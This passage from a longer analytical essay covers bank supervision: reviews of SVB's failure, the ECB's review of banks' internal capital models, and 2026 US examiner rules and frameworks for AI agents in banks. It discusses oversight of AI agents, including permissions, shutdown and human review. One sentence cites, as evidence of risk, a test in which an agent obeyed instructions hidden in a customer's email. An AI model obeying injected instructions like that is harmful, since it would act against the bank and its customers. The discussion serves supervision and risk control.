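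Defenders of stronger supervision use the same records to argue that examiners were too timid. In its review, the Federal Reserve blames looser rules and less assertive supervision after 2018, as well as SVB's own managers. If the earlier rules had still applied, SVB would have faced supervisory stress tests sooner and, by the review's estimate, would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022. The claim that supervisors' attitudes changed is harder to test. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on the banking blog bankregblog, calls the conclusions on this point the review's most interesting and also its "most nebulous".

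US agencies have since raised the standard for issuing findings. Whether that would have helped at SVB depends on the date. In mid-2022, an examiner could have pointed to billions of dollars in losses. In 2020, with interest rates close to zero, a missing back-test would have looked much more like a paperwork fault, even though the bank could have fixed the problem most cheaply then.

In *Failure of SVB Oversight*, Rosengren and Comati (2026) argue that both sides focus too much on the final years. They trace the risks back about 15 years, to when SVB first passed $10 billion in assets. For the decade before it failed, SVB's share of uninsured deposits was close to the 99th percentile among banks with $10 billion to $250 billion in assets. Its unrecognized losses on long-term securities were already above the 95th percentile before the pandemic. Examiners rated the bank every year from 2017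 but did not downgrade it until August 2022. Rosengren and Comati conclude that US supervisors react when losses appear rather than when banks take the risks, and blame a "focus on process rather than risk".

Rosengren and Comati use language that could have come from the critics in Congress, but their remedy is much more intrusive. They would have had supervisors lower SVB's liquidity rating years earlier, press the bank to find insured depositors, and make a stress test a condition of its 2021 purchase of Boston Private, a bank for wealthy customers.

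This would have been harder than it looks in hindsight. SVB's shares outperformed those of other banks for more than a decade, and an examiner in 2015 would have had to push SVB to give up a profitable strategy because of losses that had not occurred. The paper also shows that many of the banks with the highest shares of uninsured deposits at the end of 2022 still had some of the highest in 2025, so a high share alone is a poor predictor of failure. SVB was more vulnerable because it combined uninsured deposits with an unusually large portfolio of long-term securities. It reported both figures in its public filings every quarter, and an examiner could have compared them with other banks' figures without relying on SVB's assumption about how long its customers would stay.

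## The European Central Bank's review of internal models, 2016–2021

At Silicon Valley Bank, one examiner had two or three weeks to cover interest-rate risk and the investment portfolio. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, gave its inspectors far more time when it reviewed the models those banks use to calculate how much capital they need. The final report, *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), puts the average visit at about 14 weeks, with teams of eight or nine people. The teams found serious faults in models that banks had validated and supervisors had approved, and the ECB's corrections raised the banks' capital requirements.

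### Why a bank gains from a low estimate

Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The rules set a bank's minimum capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets, so a risky loan counts for more than a safe one of the same size. Under the standard approach in the Basel II rules, which took effect in 2007, an unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating counts in full. With a requirement of 8 percent, a bank needs €8 million of capital for a €100 million loan of this kind.

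A bank may instead calculate the weight from its own estimates, if its supervisor approves the models. The most important estimate is the probability of default, the chance that the borrower will default within a year. Another is loss given default, the share of the loan that the bank would then lose. Regulators had good reason to allow this, because with fixed weights a bank needs as much capital for a loan to a solid company as for one to a shaky company, and the shaky company pays more interest.

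A drawback of internal models is that a low estimate of default probability reduces the capital a bank must hold. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) puts the requirement for a €100 million unsecured loan at about €5.2 million when the default probability is 0.38 percent, the median estimate in German data. If the true probability is 0.54 percent, the bank should hold €6.1 million. The saving is proportionally largest for the safest borrowers, because the capital formula is steepest at low probabilities.

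### The same borrower at two banks

Of the 1,603 German banks in the study, 45 adopted the model-based approach. They moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time because supervisors had to examine each model first. For several years, a company could have loans from two of these banks when only one had moved the relevant portfolio. Both banks estimated the company's chance of defaulting within the year, but only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate.

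Banks' estimates of the same company's probability of default in the same year were 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimates affected their capital requirements. Across all the loans from 2008 to 2012, estimates averaged 1.8 percent in the approved portfolios and 2.6 percent in those still awaiting approval, yet defaults were more common in the approved portfolios. In the quarter of approved loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent of the loans defaulted. A rough calculation suggests that using actual default rates would have required €34.7 billion more capital, 76 percent above the existing requirement for the unsecured part of these loans.

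The banks also charged higher interest on the approved loans, 8.8 percent on average against 7.9 percent. This suggests that they knew these loans were riskier, although Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates and could do so for only a small part of the sample. It also complicates the argument that banks manage their own risks because they bear their own losses, since a bank can price a risk correctly and still leave it out of the estimate it gives its supervisor.

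Banks first moved the portfolios for which they had the most data and the best models. This choice could have distorted the comparison, but it should have made the estimates more accurate. The approved models were slightly better at ranking borrowers by risk. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain, also gave lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalized banks did. The recession can't explain the pattern, because the approved models underestimated defaults in every year, including the recovery.

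Banks apparently did not lower their default estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to internal models, but their estimates for new loans were worse. By 2009, estimates understated actual defaults by 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made the year before. Staff may have stopped entering unfavorable judgments, such as doubts about a company's managers. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. A validator who tested only how well such a model ranked borrowers could have approved it, because the model's fault was estimating defaults too low overall.

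### How the ECB inspected the models

National supervisors had interpreted the same rules differently when approving banks' models, and concern was widespread that banks' capital figures varied for reasons unrelated to risk. The ECB started its review in 2016 and spent more than a year preparing. Between spring 2017 and the end of 2019, it carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which together held more than 85 percent of the assets of the banks it supervised directly.

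The review covered nearly all the approved models for trading risks. There were too many credit models to do the same, so the ECB chose those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst, judging partly by the banks' own validation and audit reports. The selected models covered 66 percent of the relevant credit exposure. They may have been somewhat worse than average, though the ECB aimed for a representative sample.

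Each team first sent a standard request for data and checked the data it received. On site, the inspectors read the documentation, interviewed staff and ran a common set of tests. A specialist, usually from another country's supervisor or the ECB, then checked the draft report so that similar faults would lead to similar findings. Finally, the ECB compared the reports across banks, much as the Federal Reserve does in its horizontal reviews, and sometimes added findings. The process took about 30 weeks on average.

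### More than 5,800 findings

The ECB graded findings on a four-point scale by their actual or potential effect on the bank. About 30 percent were in the top two grades, referred to here as severe.

| Subject | Reviews | Findings | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit models for households and smaller firms | 85 | 2,000 | 30% |
| Data behind those models | Same 85 | 445 | 23% |
| Credit models for larger companies and financial institutions | 76 | About 1,700 | 38% |
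| Data behind those models | Same 76 | 321 | 38% |
| Market-risk models, including value at risk | 31 | More than 900 | 26% |
| Models of exposure to trading partners that might default | 8 | 236 | 23% |
| Governance, validation and audit in general | 55 shorter reviews | 45 | Not given |

The rows add up to about 5,650, slightly below the ECB's total of more than 5,800. The report does not explain the difference.

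Many of the faults were in simple arithmetic. The rules require banks to average their yearly default rates over a long period. In the ECB's illustration, a bank has 500 borrowers in the first year, of whom 25 default, and 2,400 in the seventh, of whom 55 default. The average of the seven yearly rates is 3.1 percent. At several banks, inspectors found that staff had instead divided the total defaults across all years by the total borrowers, which gives 2.7 percent in this example. This method gives more weight to the later years, when the bank had more borrowers and a lower default rate.

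Some banks also counted customers who had no loans or credit lines. These customers seldom default, so including them lowers the default rate. The choice of years can affect the rate even more. In another of the ECB's illustrations, the average default rate is 1.6 percent over 2005 to 2017 but 0.8 percent over 2013 to 2017, because the shorter period leaves out the financial crisis. Five years of data met the legal minimum, but a bank also had to show that the period was representative.

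An examiner who reads only the validation report could easily miss errors like these. The formula for the long-run average looks reasonable, so the examiner has to know which calculation the rules require and then check what the bank's staff did with the data. The faulty division in JPMorgan's spreadsheet was just as hard to see from the approval file.

Banks' estimates of loss given default were worse than their estimates of default probability. Among investigations of household and small-firm lending, 95 percent of those that covered loss given default led to at least one severe finding on it, compared with 67 percent for default probability. In every investigation that covered loss given default, the ECB found a fault in how the bank had calculated its past losses.

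### What the banks' validators had missed

Validation accounted for 14 of the 45 findings in the general review, more than any other category. Banks often lacked suitable tests or thresholds for back-testing, model stability and overrides of model output. Some had not made their validators properly independent. Few had a comprehensive framework for managing model risk.

The trading-partner models show that validation can exist and still be weak. All eight investigations produced findings on validation, and about 60 percent produced severe ones. At four of the eight banks, validators did not sufficiently challenge the developers' own tests, a weakness also present at JPMorgan in 2012. For some of the models for larger borrowers, inspectors found that the bank had set no threshold at which a poor result should lead to action, so a validator could record a bad back-test every year without anyone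 having to change the model.

Not every finding was the validators' fault. The ECB acknowledges that some arose because national supervisors had read the rules differently or had given little guidance. About 7 percent of the findings on household and small-firm models did not rest on any binding requirement, and some referred only to draft standards. The ECB was inspecting more deeply and clarifying the standard at the same time, and its figures don't separate the two effects. The miscounted borrowers are good evidence of deeper inspection, because inspectors had to look at the data to find them. A disagreement over which discount rate to apply to recovered money more likely reflects unclear rules.

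### From findings to capital

The ECB followed up with 253 formal decisions, of which 74 percent restricted or modified how a bank could use a model until it fixed the faults. A typical restriction multiplied the bank's default estimates by 1.1 to 1.2. Together with model changes the ECB approved during the review, these measures raised risk-weighted assets for the inspected models by €275 billion, or 12 percent, from €2,248 billion to €2,523 billion. At a capital requirement of 8 percent, that increase requires about €22 billion more capital. The banks' main capital ratio fell by 0.71 percentage points on average.

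The €275 billion increase is an inexact measure of error in the banks' models. Some of it came from model changes that banks had requested themselves. In other cases the bank had too little data to show how wrong its model was, and the ECB imposed a standard minimum value, which may sometimes be too cautious. Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) treats the whole amount as risk that banks had failed to report. The ECB (2021) encouraged that reading by writing in its press release that the banks "held more risks than they previously estimated".

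Even so, this is the strongest evidence among the cases that examining models can improve more than their documentation. It also fits with what Behn and colleagues found in earlier German data using a different method. The inspectors still asked for plenty of paperwork. When the rules let banks choose a method, the ECB often told them to analyze, justify or document their choice, but when the rules were specific, it more often told them to change the calculation.

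The ECB also required more capital from banks with open findings on their market-risk models. Banks multiply their value-at-risk figures by at least 3 when calculating this capital, and the ECB increased the multiplier according to the number and severity of the faults each bank had not yet fixed. The increase averaged 0.63, which raises that part of the requirement by about a fifth. Banks therefore had a direct financial reason to close findings, which in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms is a strong reward for measured work. This reward could draw staff away from problems that inspectors had not noted, but the ECB did not report whether that happened.

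The review also provides evidence that banks prepare for examinations. Some improved their models before the inspectors came, and others withdrew requests for model changes they realized would fail. In a few cases, banks asked to give up certain models and return to simpler approaches. The ECB did not count these cases, but they suggest that work done because inspectors are coming can be useful.

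### Depth against frequency

The review was slow and expensive. Outside consultants made up more than a third of the average team, and the ECB moved supervisors from other inspections to model work. The ECB gives no total cost. In April 2021, more than a year after the last visit, 55 of the 253 decisions had still not reached banks, partly because of a pause during the pandemic. Once a decision arrived, most deadlines for fixing faults allowed at least another year. The temporary restrictions therefore mattered because they raised capital requirements before the models were fixed.

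Banks had some grounds for questioning the effort's timing, because new international rules were about to ban internal estimates of loss given default for some of the portfolios with so many severe findings. GlobalCapital's *ECB* (2021), a trade-press article, noted that the review could bring forward some of those rules' effect. Banks and industry groups had also taken a close interest in the ECB's written guide to the requirements, which drew 1,103 responses in a public consultation. The ECB responded to the concern about timing by encouraging banks to combine the repairs with changes they already had to make.

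The ECB's claim that the review "fully achieved" its objectives also deserves some caution. Part of the evidence is that estimates of loss given default varied less across banks when the ECB simulated its restrictions. But applying the same minimum value to many models tends to narrow the spread even if none of them measures risk better. A stronger test would compare the repaired models' estimates with later defaults, as Behn and colleagues did for the original models.

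The review also left out much of a bank's model risk. It covered only models that set minimum capital for credit, market and counterparty risk. It excluded operational risk, such as losses from fraud or failed systems, because regulators planned to stop using internal models for it. The review would not have covered a model that blocks suspicious card payments, or an assumption about how long deposits last, like the one SVB changed in 2022.

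A team of nine working for 14 weeks spends 126 person-weeks on one investigation, assuming everyone stays throughout. That is enough time for 42 three-week visits by a single examiner. Such visits could identify overdue validations and breached limits at 42 banks, or repeatedly at one bank, but would rarely leave time to recalculate years of default rates. A deep inspection finds errors that have been in a model for a decade, but does little about a change the bank makes six months after the inspection.

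European rules partly cover that gap by requiring banks to get approval before they make material changes to their capital models. The ECB combined 81 of the 200 investigations with requests for this approval, so the timing of those 81 depended partly on when banks planned to change a model. Between investigations, supervisors compare banks' estimates with one another and read their validation reports.

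Even before the review began, the ECB had too few staff for the approval requests it received, and the repairs it ordered led to more requests. Its plans for the following years included lighter on-site visits and central teams of experts to review less important models remotely, with full investigations reserved for the most important ones.

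## What US bank examiners ask about AI in 2026, and when they can object

On November 2, 2026, a rule took effect that limits when OCC and FDIC examiners can tell a bank to fix something. Two days later, the OCC gave its examiners their first guide to asking banks about AI. Earlier in the year, the Federal Reserve had questioned banks about AI in detail and raised its own threshold for findings. A US examiner who finds a weakness in an AI system may now only be able to mention it, whereas European Central Bank inspectors who found a faulty model could restrict its use and raise the bank's capital requirement.

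### AI enters routine examinations

By June 2026, OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking about AI during ordinary examinations, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and summarized in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). They asked how banks control their AI systems, protect client data and oversee suppliers, and how they would cope if a system failed. They were particularly concerned that a system might reach or infer data it was not authorized to use, that a bank might be unable to shut it down, and that a supplier's subcontractors might have weaker security than the bank.

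The Government Accountability Office reported in May 2025 that some financial regulators were already examining banks' use of AI. Reuters' sources said the 2026 questions were meant only to help supervisors understand how banks use AI, but a question can still change what staff work on. If an examiner asks a manager at the invented car-loan bank how to shut down an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing output), and the manager doesn't know, the manager will probably find out before the next visit.

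The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the state supervisors' national association, then released its AI supervisory framework on September 16, 2026. The framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as a resource for examining both state-chartered banks and other financial firms that states license. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that it also covers generative AI, which federal agencies left out of their model-risk guidance. By mid-November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) was reporting that state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and giving firms more concrete expectations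 about what to document.

State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, according to Pape. That figure counts banks rather than assets, and many of the largest banks have national charters. For banks that alternate between state and federal examinations, the Federal Reserve now tells its examiners to rely on the state's work as far as possible in years when the state leads. A small bank may therefore get detailed questions about AI from the state one year and quite different questions from a federal examiner the next.

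A public list of questions and documents helps a bank that has no AI specialist. It also lets the bank prepare those documents and do nothing more, as banks could with the OCC's old model-risk questionnaire.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The title of the bulletin announcing the federal framework, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), could mislead readers, because in most writing about AI, superintelligence means machines that far exceed human abilities. The OCC uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore includes simple systems, such as a chatbot that tells customers when a branch closes. The OCC took it from Executive Order 14434, which the Federal Register published in October 2026.

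In practice the framework is mainly about generative AI and AI agents, because the April 2026 model-risk guidance still covers other kinds of AI. The framework has 16 components under six "pillars". The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, and a human then edited and approved it. The examples of records below draw partly on a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

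| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components | Examples of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the bank allows the system to do | Defined purpose and permitted use | Written limits on its data, tools and actions; an inventory entry naming its owner |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment | An assessment of each use, redone after major changes |
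| Control | What would prevent harmful or unauthorized actions | Human review and monitoring; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Access permissions; rules on keeping and deleting data |
| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human review and monitoring; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Performance thresholds; internal reports on incidents and exceptions |
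| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep operating | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Tested plans for suspending the system and recovering |
| Assurance | Whether the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Test results; audit reports |

Two components, human review and cybersecurity, each belong to two pillars, so the table has 18 entries. The OCC distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who approves each output or action before it takes effect, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. A bank might reasonably want a human in the loop for large payments and on the loop for routine letters.

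The OCC also gives examiners an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers, based on how much harm a failure could do, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication matters much less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether a mistake can be reversed, how sensitive the data are and how many permissions the system has.

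This approach has a practical advantage for examiners. An agent's permissions are settings in the bank's software, so an examiner can compare them with the bank's policy. She can notice that an agent whose stated job is answering questions can also send payments, even if she doesn't understand how the agent works.

### Guidance that sets no expectations

The framework is for examiners. Morrison Foerster explains that it does not set supervisory expectations for banks or create enforceable requirements. The OCC tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk, and to allow for a bank's size and complexity. It says that more consequential uses "may" warrant stronger controls, and describes what banks "may" document.

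Banks may still treat these suggestions as requirements. They typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't legally binding (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*). For example, some small banks read a phrase about fixed intervals in the 2011 model-risk guidance as a duty to validate every model every year.

The new framework contains at least one phrase that could have a similar effect. The OCC states at the start that banks don't have to define a separate AI risk appetite, or how much risk from AI the board will accept. But under the governance component, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, the board and senior managers "may establish" one. A cautious compliance officer will probably decide that having the statement is safer than explaining its absence. Writing one statement would take a bank little work, but taking the same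 approach to all 16 components could produce a great deal of documentation for a chatbot.

Canada and Singapore address their expectations to the banks themselves. Canada's bank supervisor published the final Guideline E-23, on model risk, in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline counts AI and machine-learning methods as models, so banks are expected to inventory, risk-rate and review them as they do their other models. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Under the proposal, financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it.

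These are also guidelines, not laws, but a supervisor in either country could criticize a bank just for lacking an inventory that the supervisor expects. An OCC examiner has to show that the missing inventory breaks a law or could materially harm the bank.

### The Federal Reserve's higher bar

In an internal memo dated October 29, 2025, the Federal Reserve told examiners to put material financial risks first. It made the memo public about three weeks later. In the announcement, Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said the aim of the change was to sharpen supervision's focus, not to narrow it (Federal Reserve, 2025).

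In April 2026, two senior supervision officials replaced the memo with *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026). Under the new memo, examiners may issue a finding on safety grounds only if the fault "would create a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's financial condition, or has already caused such harm. They also need enough evidence to make their estimates of probability and severity plausible. For an enforcement action, both the probability and the harm must be "abnormal", which the new memo defines as substantially higher than significant. These tests were new in April, according to the comparison in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Revises Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026).

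The memo gives two examples of clearly significant harm: a loss large enough that the bank no longer counts as well capitalized, and a rapid outflow of a significant amount of cash or other liquid assets. Smaller losses might also qualify, and the Federal Reserve is still developing other numerical tests. Examiners can refer a possible material risk to their managers if existing tools don't deal with it adequately, and the vice chair can grant exceptions to the standard.

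The principles also change how examiners close findings. As under the OCC's policy, examiners must normally rely on a bank's internal auditors, if they are effective, to confirm that a fault is fixed, then close the finding without testing whether the fix lasts. If it doesn't last, examiners can issue a new finding or take stronger action.

This saves everyone from checking the same work twice, and it stops examiners from keeping a finding open indefinitely. It works less well for AI systems that change often. Suppose a bank removes an agent's unnecessary permissions in March and the auditors confirm it. In June the supplier releases an update, and a software team restores the permissions to make the new version work. By then the finding is closed, and the next examination may be a year away. Until then, only the bank's own monitoring is likely to catch the problem.

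Guynn and Williams also reward banks for finding their own problems. If a bank identifies a problem serious enough for a finding and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will normally treat it as a supervisory observation instead. This gives banks a reason to look for weaknesses, and it could usefully redirect effort at banks that might once have avoided looking in case an examiner read the results.

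The policy may also encourage a burst of work before examinations, because a bank has to find a fault and start fixing it but doesn't have to finish. If managers know that examiners will arrive in May, they have a strong incentive to search for problems in April and less incentive to in June. That would be better than no search, but a bank that tests its AI agents once a year will miss many of the changes between tests.

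The Federal Reserve is cutting back its horizontal reviews, which compare banks with one another. At firms with $100 billion or more in assets, staff may conduct one only if the deputy director of supervision decides that its benefits exceed its costs. The Federal Reserve has replaced large annual reviews with smaller ones of similar firms, and it expects banks to get the results sooner. It will share the comparisons with participating banks but won't criticize a bank for falling short of the group's best practice.

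Comparing banks is especially valuable when a technology is new. An examiner at one bank may think it normal for a single employee to supervise 50 AI agents. If she learned that seven similar banks allow no more than ten, she would at least know to ask why her bank allows more. The smaller reviews could still provide this comparison, but only if the Federal Reserve chooses to conduct one on AI.

### Reviewing the findings already open

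In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing existing examination findings under its new principles. It finished the first phase in March and aimed to finish the rest by the middle of the year. Supervisors closed findings where banks had fully fixed the problem, and closed others or reduced them to observations because the faults did not meet the new standard. The counts below are from the end of 2025, just before the review.

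| Type of firm | Firms | Open findings | Findings per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest US banking groups | 8 | 121 | 15 |
| Other US firms with at least $100 billion in assets | 16 | 162 | 10 |
| Foreign firms with at least $100 billion in US assets | 17 | 174 | 10 |
| US firms with $10 billion to $100 billion | 98 | 154 | 1.6 |
| Firms with less than $10 billion | 3,316 | 1,007 | 0.3 |

These five groups had 1,618 open findings. The Federal Reserve reported in June that the number of open findings at banks with under $100 billion in assets had kept falling in 2026, partly because of the review, but it did not publish how many findings it had closed or reduced. It also did not separate findings that banks had fixed from those that no longer met the standard, so the decline could reflect improvements at banks, a change in what supervisors consider worth pursuing, or both.

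The review matters for AI because information technology and operational risk, including cybersecurity, made up the largest category of open findings at US banks with less than $100 billion in assets. Faults in an AI agent's permissions or shutdown controls would usually fall into that category. Most such faults have not yet cost the bank anything, which makes them the hardest to defend under a test based on financial harm.

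### The OCC and FDIC rule

The OCC and the FDIC put their new standard into a regulation, which is harder for a later administration to reverse than a memo. They issued the final rule on August 27, and it took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Alongside the rule, the OCC published its internal manual on findings for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026), so banks can now read the instructions their examiners follow.

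Under the rule, summarized in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), an examiner can issue an MRA if the bank has violated a banking law or regulation. An examiner can also issue one if the bank's conduct departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and either has caused material financial harm or is reasonably expected to cause it "under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions". A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also counts. Damage to the bank's reputation does not, unless it affects the bank's finances.

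This is a lower bar than the one the agencies set for calling a practice "unsafe or unsound", which requires that material harm be likely. They need that finding for many enforcement actions. The rule's explanatory text, OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), says that foreseeable conditions can include several possible outcomes, not just the most probable one. The agencies argue that examiners could have used the standard throughout 2022 to warn Silicon Valley Bank about rising interest rates, but they don't make the same claim about 2020, before rates began to rise.

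The rule does not bind every examiner. The Federal Reserve did not join it but has adopted similar standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). Ncontracts, a compliance-software company, points out in its *September 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026) that state examiners are not bound either. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient than federal ones from 1996 to 2010. On AI, state examiners could be the stricter ones, because they have a new list of documents to request and no federal rule prevents them from objecting when one is missing.

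### An agent with too many permissions

Suppose the invented national bank, with $4 billion in assets, uses an AI agent to answer borrowers' questions and refund overpayments on car loans. The agent needs to send refunds of up to $500. To save time, the software team gave it a login that can send any payment to any account. It has never misused the login. In November 2026 an OCC examiner compares the agent's written purpose with its permissions and notices the mismatch.

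The examiner must decide whether the bank has departed from generally accepted standards. She has a good case on the AI agent's access, since giving each user only the access it needs is a long-established principle of computer security. She would find it harder to object that one employee reviews 2,000 of the agent's decisions a day, because banks have not used agents long enough to agree on how many is too many.

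Some banks and other commenters had foreseen this difficulty and asked the OCC and FDIC to clarify how the standard applies to emerging risks and novel activities. The agencies declined to write a list and left the question to examiners' judgment, based on "objective facts and sound reasoning". They said a bank need not follow best practices, including those that supervisors identify in horizontal reviews, but best practices may be the only standards available for AI agents for some time.

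The examiner must then consider the financial harm. Suppose the bank earns $40 million a year and has $360 million of capital and $3 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12 percent. It needs at least 10 percent to count as well capitalized. How much it could lose depends mostly on its other controls.

| Limit on the login and how often staff check payments | Largest plausible loss | Capital ratio afterward |
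|---|---|---|
| $2 million a day, checked daily | $2 million | 11.9% |
| $2 million a day, checked after 20 working days | $40 million | 10.7% |
| No limit, with $150 million of cash available | $150 million | 7.0% |

With daily checks, the loss would be a small fraction of a year's profit, and the examiner could probably write only an observation. With monthly checks, the bank could lose a full year's profit, and she could reasonably call that loss material. If the bank had no limit, the loss would also meet the Federal Reserve's clearest test of significant harm, because the bank would no longer be well capitalized.

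Examiners therefore have to assess the controls around the agent as well as the agent itself, which is a strength of the new standard. An examiner who recorded only "excessive permissions" would treat all three banks alike, although one faces a loss 75 times as large as another.

The probability is much harder to estimate. Useful evidence might include an incident at another bank, or a test in which the agent obeyed instructions hidden in a customer's email. In discussing ordinary cybersecurity, the OCC and FDIC write that unsupported operating systems and poorly managed software updates may be hard to offset with other controls, and that attackers commonly exploit them. The examiner could argue that an agent's excessive permissions are a similar weakness.

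But if a bank has never tested its agent, the examiner has no test results to cite. The standard could therefore slightly reward banks for not testing, unless the examiner can show that failing to test is itself imprudent. The Federal Reserve's lenient treatment of self-reported faults counters this incentive at the banks it supervises, because a bank that tests and discovers a weakness can usually avoid a supervisory finding by starting to fix it.

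Suppose she estimates a 1 percent chance each year of losing $40 million. The expected loss is $400,000 a year, and the software team could correct the permissions in an afternoon, so the repair is clearly worthwhile. But how little work a repair would take is not a factor in either the rule or the Federal Reserve's test, and the bank could argue that nobody "reasonably expects" an event with a 1 percent chance.

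The result might be different if the login exposed customers' personal data and broke a banking-related law. The examiner could then issue an MRA without showing material harm to the bank's finances if, for example, the violation was widespread or could reasonably be expected to have more than a minimal adverse effect on customers. Some privacy faults may therefore be easier to pursue than payment faults that put far more money at risk.

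An examiner who can only write an observation can't demand a plan or track the bank's response. She also can't require managers to tell the board, criticize them for declining, or treat their repeated refusals as a finding, according to Ncontracts. The bank will very likely fix the login anyway, because it costs almost nothing. Managers could more easily ignore an observation that they need to hire three people to review the agent's decisions.

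### Distraction or early warning

Bowman and many bankers believe that examiners had come to give process too much weight. Their best evidence is the ratings of large banks. American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports that the share rated well managed fell to about a third in 2023, although capital and liquidity across the banking system remained above the legal minimums. In a February 2025 speech, Bowman asked whether subjective judgments about nonfinancial matters were driving the ratings. Losing the well-managed label can block a bank's mergers and new branches.

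The Federal Reserve has since changed the definition so that a bank can be slightly deficient in one of three areas and still count as well managed. About 80 percent of large firms now qualify. Much of the rise comes from the new definition, so it is weak evidence that management improved. Bowman originally made a stronger point, which is that if two-thirds of large banks fail a management test while nearly all have adequate capital, the test may not identify the dangerous ones.

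However, capital and liquidity are not a complete check on the ratings, because both can look adequate until shortly before a bank fails. They are an even weaker guide to operational risks, since a bank's capital ratio does not show, for example, whether an AI agent has access to the payment system.

Bowman wants low-risk uses of AI to be regulated more lightly, as Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported in July. Bowman was speaking about draft international guidance on AI from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries. The Federal Reserve hoped to complete the guidance later in the year as part of the US presidency of the G20, according to the text of her speech in *Regulatory Dispatch* (2026). This part of her position has considerable merit, because a bank that has to document a drafting assistant as thoroughly as a payment agent has less time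 for the payment agent.

Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, cast the only vote against the new definition of a well-managed bank. In public comments on the OCC and FDIC rule, some opponents argued that supervisors who wait until harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it. Others worried about unlikely risks with a very large impact. One said that a test based on material harm would fall disproportionately on small banks and seldom apply to large ones. This is plausible because a loss that would cripple a small bank may have little effect on a very large one.

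The agencies have partial answers. They point out that an examiner can issue an MRA before harm becomes likely. They also lower the threshold for material harm at riskier and more complex banks, where examiners may look at the damage to a single business line or product. The harm from a faulty AI agent in a giant bank's credit-card division could therefore meet that threshold even if the loss were small for the bank as a whole.

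The OCC and FDIC are less convincing on incentives. Some commenters warned that banks might improve their financial results at the expense of controls. The agencies replied that they expect banks to operate prudently and that supervisors would deal with any material financial risks. But the commenters were worried that a bank might cut a control before anyone could show that cutting it posed a material risk.

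Some supporters of the rule question whether examiners will change their behavior at all. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, welcomes the rule as a restraint on examiners who overreach, but warns that the shift may remain "largely theoretical" without internal guardrails and cultural change. If the forum is right, banks will keep treating examiners' remarks as instructions, and an observation about an AI agent will have nearly the same effect as a finding.

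In September 2026 a group of state attorneys general who want stricter federal rules for AI warned Congress that it threatens the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts their position with that of the federal banking agencies, which had left AI agents out of their guidance all year. Six weeks later, the OCC's framework partly filled that gap for examiners but added no requirements for banks.

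The argument for early warning is stronger for AI agents than for ordinary lending. Examiners have decades of data on how weak lending standards turn into losses, so they can often support an estimate of harm before it occurs. They have very little such data on agents. If they must show that a loss is probable before they object, they will therefore have to withhold more of their justified warnings about AI, along with the unjustified ones. But examiners with so little loss data can also be wrong about which gaps in a bank's AI documents matter, so not every gap deserves a finding.

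Supervisors could gather that evidence by recording which AI weaknesses they mentioned, which ones banks fixed and which later caused losses. But the new rule bars OCC and FDIC examiners from tracking whether a bank acts on an observation, so they will have trouble learning whether the weaknesses that fall below the threshold for objecting should have been above it.

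## Which AI risks in banks fall between examinations or outside the records

Examiners can easily miss an AI weakness that appears after they leave, or one in a system that the bank never listed. If examinations influence which risks banks work on, banks would probably neglect these risks most. This is hard to test for AI because examination reports are confidential and banks have used generative AI and AI agents for only a few years. The best-documented precedent involves an older kind of automated system, the software that banks use to detect money laundering.

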